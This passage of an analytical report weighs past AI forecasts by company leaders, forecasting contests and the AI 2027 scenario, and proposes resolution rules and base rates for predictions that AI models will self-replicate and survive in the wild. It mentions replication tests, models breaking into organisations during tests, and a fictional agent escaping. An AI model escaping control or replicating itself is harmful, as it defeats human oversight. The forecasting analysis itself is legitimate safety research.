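The trend towards earlier dates has not been uniform. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028. Models set new records on many benchmarks during that period.

The definition may explain some of this. To count, a single system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on two written tests, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within a limited amount of play. A company can build a much better programming agent without trying any of these, so the date depends partly on whether anyone attempts them. Dates also move later when an expected event fails to happen. Eleven months passed between the two readings, so if the median moved by less than that, the expected wait became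 shorter even though the date moved later.

Over a longer period, Metaculus users, like other forecasters, came to expect general AI sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 the users' estimates of the time until its arrival had fallen from 50 years to around five, for both weak and strong versions. They also point out that hardly any forecasts of general AI have resolved, which leaves little evidence for measuring forecasters' calibration.

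*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40 per cent, but the programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

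These forecasters expected too much of AI, the opposite of the error in the contests. Models did very well on programming benchmarks in early 2025, and experts wrongly inferred that they would also save time in large, familiar projects with unwritten standards. The result is still valid evidence about forecasting, but it is out of date as a description of AI. Kwa's 2026 estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers suggests how much had changed.

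Office work shows a milder version of this gap. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI answers to thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If success falls with task length as gradually as it does for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, this rise amounts to about one doubling of the time horizon. METR's doubling time of 89 days would produce five doublings in those 15 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the standard of success differ, but it suggests that AI improved more slowly on ordinary work than on software tests.

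Mertens and colleagues also found that performance rose gradually across many tasks instead of jumping in a few. If recent trends continue, they expect models to do most text-based tasks at a barely acceptable standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Their study is a reason to expect some delay between benchmark records and practical use, but it does not suggest that the practical ability will never arrive.

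### From test scores to the open internet

These errors apply to some steps of self-replication more than others. Installing a model on an unfamiliar machine resembles a programming benchmark because the agent can tell whether it has succeeded, and developers can train models on many such tasks. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would gain abilities of this kind. Anthropic's simplified test is much like the benchmarks they misjudged, since it involves unlocked devices and a clear goal. A sceptic who thinks that small models are years away from passing it should therefore probably shorten the estimate.

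Breaking into computers is similar in some ways, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked. In the incidents of 2026, models got into real organisations during tests, which suggests that such skills may not stay in the laboratory.

Surviving for months is a different kind of problem because the copies would have to avoid people who are looking for them and who change their methods. The closest row in the table covers images deliberately altered to make the model fail, and it is the only row in which AI did worse than the forecasters expected. One benchmark from 2022 is weak evidence, but it fits the general experience that models are easier to improve on a fixed test than against an opponent.

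The Institute found no clear relationship between how accurately people answered the tournament's short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. The people whose Olympiad forecasts were closest therefore have no special authority on whether a botnet could take over the internet.

Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress on benchmarks are fairly good evidence that they also underestimate its progress on the technical steps of replication, but weak evidence that they underestimate its ability to survive in the wild. Forecasters could keep the same median date for survival but give more probability to much earlier dates, since Steinhardt's forecasters went wrong partly by not allowing enough for techniques that nobody had tried yet.

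## Dated predictions by company leaders and scenario writers

Forecasts of self-replicating AI come largely from people who run AI companies or used to work for them, while most survey respondents and forecasting contestants are outside those companies. Company leaders have usually predicted dates that were too early, though they were often right about what the technology would eventually do. Scenario writers have predicted some developments too early and others too late.

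### Radiologists and robotaxis

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

How wrong Hinton was depends on what "better than radiologists" covers. In a 2020 study by Google researchers, an AI system read mammograms more accurately than any of six radiologists. But radiologists also decide which scans patients need and discuss the results with other doctors, and no AI system does the whole job. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is fair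 about the technology, but a country that had followed his advice would now be short of radiologists, because they take nearly a decade to train.

Predictions about self-driving cars missed by more. In October 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch". Tesla did not make the drive in 2017. In April 2019 Musk said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Tesla began carrying paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, four and a half years after the end of 2020, with a small number of cars in Austin and an employee in each.

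Ford also announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company building the system. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote in 2016 that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025.

The forecasters had all seen self-driving cars work. In 1995 a computer steered a Carnegie Mellon University van for 98 per cent of a roughly 2,800-mile trip across the United States. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after that race.

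The delay was so long because a successful demonstration reveals little about rare failures. A car that completes 100 trips without an accident could still average one every 33 trips (the limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval), which no taxi company could accept. Palisade's replication experiments resemble the desert race, since the researchers prepared the test environment and kept everyone else out of it. The comparison with cars is weaker for the spread of copies, because a program can fail on most machines and still multiply, but stronger for long survival, where one careless mistake might reveal many copies at once.

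Musk's predictions about AI in general have also been early. In 2024 he predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk has since moved his date for artificial general intelligence to the end of 2026, according to *situational awareness a two year scorecard*.

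The programmer Victor Taelin made a prediction that was easier to judge because it didn't depend on the meaning of "smarter". He offered to bet up to 100k that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could. He was also wrong.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei's forecast about code is a better guide to the replication forecasts, because he made two of those himself and because Anthropic has published figures to check the code forecast against. In a March 2025 interview, he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions.

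The deadline for the 90 per cent prediction was September 2025. That month Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 per cent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". That qualification was missing from headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

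Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the prediction was false. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in October 2025, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, or accepted into code that other employees might use. A minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. He relied partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders could not check his estimate, but it fits the figures Anthropic published later. The company reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its merged code in May 2026 and over 90 per cent in September 2026.

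If the share was still below 90 per cent in May, AI reached Amodei's mark 14 to 18 months after his forecast, or 8 to 12 months after the end of his predicted range. Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that it would take 9 to 15 months in all, so his guess was probably a little early too.

Greenblatt also tried to measure how badly Amodei had done. He reads "three to six months" as giving about a 65 per cent chance that AI would reach the mark within six months, and so a 35 per cent chance that it would take longer. He thinks his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by slightly more than one bit, which means he would have given what actually happened more than twice the probability Amodei did, or above 70 per cent. A modest advantage on a single question is not enough to show that Amodei is a poor forecaster.

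### Whose code, and how to count it

The discussion so far treats the forecast as a claim about Anthropic, which Greenblatt calls the charitable interpretation. But Amodei said "the code" while discussing what AI would do to jobs, so many listeners must have thought he meant programmers in general. The Information, a technology publication, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast on that reading. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40 per cent of all code, but only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is poor evidence for those percentages, but the grade seems right, since even Google put the AI-written share of its own code at only 75 per cent in April 2026.

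Someone could defend Amodei's prediction by applying it to a narrower group. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months. His figure of 100 per cent was for his own work.

| Code counted | Share written by AI | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
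| Boris Cherny's own | 100% in January 2026 | Unknown |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Perhaps |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Roughly |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 | No |
| Google's new code | 75% in April 2026 | No |
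| Production code everywhere | 20 to 25% in autumn 2025, by Claude's estimate | No |

Merged code across the whole company seems the fairest basis for a forecast about Anthropic. It is what most people mean by the code a software company writes, and it excludes single-use scripts.

These percentages don't measure how much faster the work goes. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day by hand, and AI now adds 900 lines of minor tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI then writes 90 per cent of the code, but the team's important output has not changed. If the 900 lines were as valuable as the 100, output would be ten times as high, which is roughly what Amodei claimed for the teams at Anthropic. Greenblatt guessed that engineers' productivity had less than doubled. Around that time, Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of 20 to 40 per cent, in results published with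 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A reader of Redwood Research's post objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of the code they merge. The reader would have expected at least a fourfold gain if AI really wrote 90 per cent of that code. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that the additional code was worth having.

Greenblatt was less concerned about the missed date than about Amodei calling the forecast true. Anthropic wants people to trust its reports about what its models can do, and Greenblatt suggested that it publish an official document that gives the share of code written by AI and defines that measure. He also pointed out that critics often misquote the other half of the forecast, about "essentially all of the code". Amodei said that this "may" happen within twelve months, so it is hard to hold him to it, although Anthropic had clearly not reached that point by March 2026.

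### Forecasts that are still open

In March 2025 Anthropic also told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined these systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, Amodei had written that such a system could carry out tasks lasting weeks and run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

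In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt broke this description of powerful AI into three testable abilities. Without human help, it could do all or nearly all AI research and development, and all or nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields. It could also automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He will count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. This test is lenient, because people could still dispute the result if a system had only one of them. He gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6 per cent chance.

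He didn't want to wait until July 2027 to find out, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to earlier milestones, compressing the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to 60 per cent of its length. On that schedule, AI would have to succeed by September 2026 at 90 per cent of the engineering tasks that take a person at an AI company a few weeks, and do virtually all research engineering by December 2026.

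AI seems to have missed the September milestone by a wide margin. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam examined data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. He found that models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its models could be further along, but they would have to be enormously better to have met the milestone.

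Greenblatt's expectations were also wrong, but unlike Anthropic's, they were too low. He argued from METR's trend that AI would have an 80 per cent time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of four hours by early that year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt acknowledges that he also expected AI's 50 per cent time horizon on large programming tasks with easily checked results to be four times its horizon on METR's tasks, when it now looks about 20 times as long. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's November estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic's prediction still looks more likely to fail than not, but a 6 per cent chance of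 it coming true now seems too low.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given probabilities, which Amodei rarely does. According to The Decoder, in May 2026 he put the chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. If the 30 per cent covers all of 2027 and that year passes without such a system, his figures imply a chance of about 43 per cent for 2028.

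People will still have to agree on what counts as a successor. One of Hintze's tiny networks already writes a program that trains the network's replacement. Clark presumably meant a leading model that builds a better one, and outsiders may find it hard to confirm that nobody at the company helped.

Sam Altman described March 2028 as OpenAI's internal goal for having an automated AI researcher and said the company might fail completely to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The date is more a target than a forecast, so missing it would not make his prediction record worse.

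### What 2026 looked like from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021. It describes the next five years of AI year by year. He anticipated the popularity of chatbots and American restrictions on chip exports more than a year before either happened.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The increase in AI propaganda he described did not happen. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* writers has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than people feared.

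Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to judge Kokotajlo's story generously. The story is also famous partly because its predictions turned out well. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone rereads the forecasts that failed. Still, luck alone would be unlikely to get so many specific details roughly right, and two of the errors came from expecting events too late.

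### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions that the AI Futures Project could check later. The project published the results in early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, it estimated a "pace", or how fast the real world moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that the real world kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

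OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, its valuation reached $500 billion in June, but the real valuation reached that level in October. The growth took six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. Combining all the measures, the project estimated that overall progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

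That figure depends on how the project took the average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If all 15 count equally, the mean pace is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. The project sensibly averaged within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave a lower figure.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those waiting times by the pace of progress relative to the scenario gives adjusted dates. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the wait becomes 32 to 51 months, which puts the transition between December 2027 and mid-2029. At 84 per cent, the transition would begin in May 2027. The project then moved its estimate later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected slower growth in training compute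 and research staff.

In the scenario, the fictional Agent-2 might be able to escape and replicate in January 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would gain that ability in December 2027, although hacking and replication skills may not improve at the same rate as revenue or benchmark scores.

### The trouble with marking your own work

Forecasters who grade themselves can make many small decisions in their own favour. AI 2027 predicted that people would give coding agents instructions through Slack or Teams. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, it did not find much use of either. An outside grader might have marked the prediction wrong, but the project judged it correct in spirit because people were using agents more independently.

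The project did not always grade itself leniently, however. It had predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but conceded that the top companies were at most about two months apart. It also published all its quantitative predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so anyone can regrade them.

A grade can change without any change in the world. The scenario included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. The project later decided that its starting value for early 2025 had been too high, which lowered its score on this measure. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this revision was the main reason for an especially low score of 17 per cent. The grader also said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

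METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the project's published graph, which contained an error.

Naam made a much harsher comparison between the scenario's task lengths and the OpenAI and Google data, concluding that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. He credits the forecasters with warning that benchmark tasks and real work could differ significantly. METR had put the difference at up to ten times, because an expert who already knows the material works much faster than the people METR times.

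Greenblatt's estimate is far smaller, a factor of two or three. In the Redwood Research post on easily checked tasks, he says AI's time horizon is that much shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Naam's comparison uses an 80 per cent success rate and Greenblatt discusses 50 per cent, which may explain part of the disagreement. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 100 means a delay of a little over two years, and a factor of three means about six months. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted.

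### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The *AI 2027* forecasters have repeatedly changed their dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The project had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. In January 2026, HotNews.ro, citing the Guardian, reported forecasts of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

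The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

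The large revision came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. A company with such a system would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AIs. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

They calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This follows from METR's estimates if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase of 0.9. By this measure, Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive forecast.

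Such an unlikely result probably means the model was wrong, though the measurement could be wrong instead. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model. Yet one of their new estimates, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping that model and discarding every simulated future that does not match METR's figure of 1.7. Few simulations can have matched it, and those that did may have done so for the wrong reasons. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These seem more trustworthy because they don't depend on rare outcomes from a model that has just failed.

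Others drew weaker conclusions from the same study. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the forecasters should have revised their dates months sooner, because AI companies had been describing the acceleration all along. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

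A good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to move a date later should move it now. Moving a date in both directions is therefore not a fault, but the size of the changes is more worrying. Lifland's median moved by about three years in under three months, so anyone who relies on a date from this group should allow for an error of at least that size.

The changes also affect when *AI 2027* implies that AI could replicate itself. If AI were five months ahead of the scenario in every respect, Agent-2's ability to escape and copy itself would have existed by August 2026, 16 months before the date implied by the 65 per cent pace. The AI Futures Project measured the speed of AI research in November and a mixture of other things in its earlier grading, but it did not test whether a model could copy itself in either case.

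### Date, direction or definition

The cases that have come due can be compared by how long each forecaster expected to wait.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Under 4 years for mammograms in one study, over 10 for the whole job |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | At most 20 months | Over 7 years so far |
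| Kokotajlo, 2021: American limits on chip exports to China | About 3 years | 14 months |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI wins at Diplomacy | About 4 years | 15 months |
| Amodei, 2025: 90% of merged code at Anthropic | 3 to 6 months | 14 to 18 months |

The company leaders in these cases predicted events much too early. Kokotajlo, who was not selling a product, predicted some events too early and others too late. This fits the suspicion that commercial interest leads people to predict earlier dates, but these are only a few famous cases.

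Insiders were rarely wrong about whether a technical ability would improve. Programs did get better at reading scans, driving cars and writing code. The forecasters were less accurate about the social effects, as hospitals kept hiring radiologists, people kept their cars and AI propaganda had less influence than expected. This record therefore gives more support to a claim that small models will soon pass a replication test than to a claim that AI will take over the internet.

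Vague definitions make forecasting errors hard to measure and tend to help the forecaster. Amodei could call his forecast "absolutely true" because he had never said whose code he meant. His September 2026 warning about "the entire internet" is also vague.

AI's share of code took three to four times as long to reach 90 per cent as the midpoint of Amodei's forecast range. If his botnet warning were early by the same factor, AI would gain that ability between September 2029 and September 2030 instead of by September 2027. One forecast about programming is weak evidence for such a correction, and Anthropic could raise the share of AI-written code by having its own engineers use AI more, whereas no one could legally speed up the arrival of a botnet in that way.

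## How to judge a forecast before its date

Most of the replication forecasts have not reached their deadlines, and the failure of other people's predictions does not show that these will fail. For *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked 32 experts to suggest research priorities for AI forecasting. Fifteen replied, and the twelve who then rated the suggestions placed finding ways to validate partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities. Several useful checks already exist, and most need only simple arithmetic.

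### Deciding what would count

Amodei's 2024 forecast became a question on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, mostly with play money. The market price serves as a probability. In *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*, traders bet on whether models would be able to "replicate and survive in the wild". The answer would be YES if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had sufficiently met this condition, and otherwise NO on 1 January 2026.

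Under the rule, the evidence pointed to NO. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. In October 2026, Anthropic described small replicators as months away, so it probably hadn't announced a surviving one in 2025.

The traders were betting on what Amodei and three companies would announce, so a NO on these terms is very weak evidence about the models. An unsupported claim by Amodei would have counted, even though a finding by METR would not. One trader commented that the clause about Amodei was the only reason not to bet the price down to zero.

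The question also changed Amodei's forecast. He had said "pretty close to being able" and had given a range that ran to 2028. The question used only the first year of that range and left out "pretty close", as did the headline of Futurism's article on the interview. A NO at the end of 2025 therefore did not mean his forecast was wrong.

Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* uses a much better rule, taken from Metaculus. Traders bet on whether, according to credible sources, an AI system will replicate onto at least 50 devices before 2030. At least one copy must itself have made a copy, and at least ten of the devices must have a different owner from the rest. A worm that a criminal releases on purpose counts if it can keep spreading without further signals from its operator. In April 2025 the price was 82 per cent.

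This rule settles the dispute about human-launched worms, but 15 television boxes that jointly run one model might still count as 15 devices, even though they hold a single copy. The rule also sets no minimum time for the copies to last, so it covers "replicate" but not "survive".

Forecasters can also name an outside judge. In Metaculus' *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* (2023), the judge was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became METR. The 106 forecasters put the chance at 1.8 per cent. An independent tester has less reason to exaggerate than a company, but how the question is resolved then depends on whether that tester runs the test, and under what name.

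Even a careful definition can cover cases it wasn't meant to. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "out of power", which included being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Traders could argue that this applied if he missed an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift.

The word "or" caused a more serious problem in Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, which resolved YES in May 2025. Under the policy it cites, a model reaches ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing "low-level autonomous capabilities". A model could have met that definition through misuse risk alone, without getting any closer to replicating. The YES does mean that Amodei's other forecast from the Klein interview, ASL-3 in 2024 or 2025, was correct.

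A better rule for "replicate and survive in the wild" would require a test and allow for its absence. It might read as follows:

- YES if, by 31 December 2028, an independent tester reports that a model obtained its own computers in a realistic network, put working copies of itself there, and still had copies running after 30 days of attempts to remove them, in at least five of ten trials.
- NO if testers have tried this with the leading models and none succeeded that often.
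- No result if nobody has run the test.

The third outcome matters most, because without it, silence counts as evidence that the ability does not exist.

### Choosing what to compare it with

Once the rule is clear, a forecaster can base a first estimate on how similar predictions turned out. That estimate depends heavily on which predictions the forecaster considers similar. The table applies Laplace's rule for short records to four sets of cases.

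| Reference class | Came true on time, or AI beat the forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of human-level AI due by 2012 | 0 of 15 | 6% |
| Promises about cars by Musk (two), Ford and Lyft's president | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Near dates for AI abilities by Hinton, Musk, Taelin and Amodei (two) | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Contest and panel forecasts of AI test results | 6 of 7 | 78% |

All four classes are small, so a single verdict can change an estimate a lot. If Hinton gets credit for the mammogram study, the third row becomes 2 of 5 and its estimate rises to 43 per cent. The last row, unlike the others, counts how often AI did better than outsiders expected, but Anthropic's projection is a developer's own extrapolation and may already allow for fast progress.

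Other extrapolations of a narrow measure might be a closer comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 on one accepted scale. Extending the line gave 1997 as the year a program could beat Kasparov, and one did beat him that year. Simon and Newell, who had only a few promising programs as evidence, had missed the same event by 30 years. Anthropic's projection is somewhere between these two cases, because it is based on a trend in scores but has only a handful of trials to connect a score with replication.

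A forecaster can weight each class by how closely it resembles the new case and average the estimates, rather than pick one class. Anthropic's end-2026 projection concerns a fixed test, so someone might give 60 per cent of the weight to test results, 30 per cent to insiders' near dates and 5 per cent to each of the others, for an estimate of 56 per cent. Long survival on the internet looks more like turning a demonstration into a dependable product, so they might give 50 per cent to cars, 30 per cent to insiders and 10 per cent to each of the others, for an estimate of 25 per cent. The weights are matters of judgement, and stating them lets critics say which ones they dispute.

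A forecaster can also start without a list of past predictions. Tom Davidson's method for this, developed at Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), was to imagine someone who knew when people began trying to build human-level AI, that they had not yet succeeded, and roughly how often comparable research goals succeed, but who knew nothing about the current state of AI.

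In the simplest version, every year is one trial. If *p* is the chance of success in the first year and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Laplace's rule sets *p* at one half, which would have meant even odds of human-level AI in the first year of research. Davidson considered roughly 1 in 300 more sensible, based on how often other ambitious but feasible projects succeed. With 64 failed years up to 2020, the chance of success in the following 16 years is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4 per cent. He also counted trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of years. His overall estimate for 2036 was about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

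The same formula gives a starting estimate for the first publicly confirmed replication outside a test. Suppose we count from 2023, when METR tested for the ability, and that the first-year chance was 1 in 10. After four years without a case, the chance of one from 2027 to 2029 is 3 / (9 + 4 + 3), or 19 per cent. A first-year chance of 1 in 50 gives 5 per cent, and 1 in 3 gives 33 per cent.

The choice of trial matters even more. If each trial is a fixed amount of AI research, and the amount grows by half every year, the next three years contain about three times as many trials as the past four, which raises the estimate from 19 per cent to 58 per cent. Davidson's method is useful mainly as a check on other estimates. Someone who accepts Manifold's price of 82 per cent should be able to name the evidence, such as the laboratory tests, that justifies going so far above these figures.

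### What an uneventful year tells us

A forecast with a range of dates should change as the dates pass. Amodei gave no probability for his range of 2025 to 2028. If he meant, for illustration, 70 per cent spread evenly over the four years, each year would have a probability of 17.5 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent would be the probability that it happens later or never.

If the predicted event has not happened by the end of 2026, the 35 per cent assigned to the first two years is ruled out. That leaves 65 per cent, of which 2027 and 2028 make up 35. The chance for those two years is therefore 0.35/0.65, or 54 per cent. If 2027 also passes without the event, the chance for 2028 is 0.175/0.475, or 37 per cent.

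Two quiet years should reduce confidence in the forecast from 70 to 54 per cent, which is far from refuting it. The drop is smaller if the forecaster put most of the probability on the later years. With 10 per cent on the first two years and 60 per cent on the last two, the chance after two quiet years is 0.60/0.90, or 67 per cent. Nobody should switch to this later-weighted split after the quiet years have passed.

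The calculation assumes that people would have noticed if the forecast had come true. That is reasonable for an event like a huge botnet, but Amodei was talking about an ability, which may exist unobserved. Suppose there is only an even chance that somebody would have publicly demonstrated the ability if it had arrived by now. At the end of 2026 there would be a 21 per cent chance that it already existed and a 42 per cent chance that it would arrive in the next two years. The total for the whole range would be 64 per cent, only slightly below the original 70. Weak testing makes a forecast of ability harder to disprove, which is one more reason to want better tests.

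Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) once gave a median of 5 November 2026, with a quarter of the probability after 16 October 2027. If the ability had not appeared by the first date, half of the probability would remain, and half of that would fall before the second date. The median would then move to 16 October 2027, even if forecasters had learned nothing else.

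These numbers came from only two forecasters. When a third joined, the Metaculus forecast moved almost six months earlier, to 13 May 2026. By coincidence, Palisade published its replication experiments that month. Whether the experiments fulfilled the prediction depends on whether "capable" means capable in a laboratory.

### Signs agreed in advance

The passing of time is a weak test of a forecast, so it helps to look for earlier events that one view predicts and another does not. In a project with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, Metaculus began with four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and whether laboratories and countries cooperated. Experts then named and ranked developments that would lead towards each one. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning a response to such signs, so that decision-makers reconsider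 their plans when, for example, AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

The best early signs are those that the two sides predict differently. Greenblatt's milestones for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI are an example. In his timeline for Redwood Research, AI would succeed at most day-long engineering tasks by March 2026 and most two-week tasks by June. He also suggested checking this from outside the company by halving METR's 50 per cent time horizons, because work inside a company is harder.

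On this conversion, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours becomes six hours, not far short of the working day that the fast timeline required by March. That timeline was therefore doing fairly well at that point, even though AI seems to have missed the September milestone badly. The June milestone is no help in judging the forecast, because it corresponds to about 160 hours on METR's tasks, and METR calls its measurements unreliable above about 16 hours.

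Each side should also write down how likely it thinks the sign is. In an invented example about replication, one side expects small models to learn to carry out long sequences of steps about as quickly as their general scores rise, and the other expects them to keep failing at these for years. The sign is that, by the end of March 2027, an independent tester reports a model of up to 30 billion parameters passing most of *RepliBench*'s Recursive Replication tasks. The first side puts the chance at 60 per cent and the second at 15 per cent.

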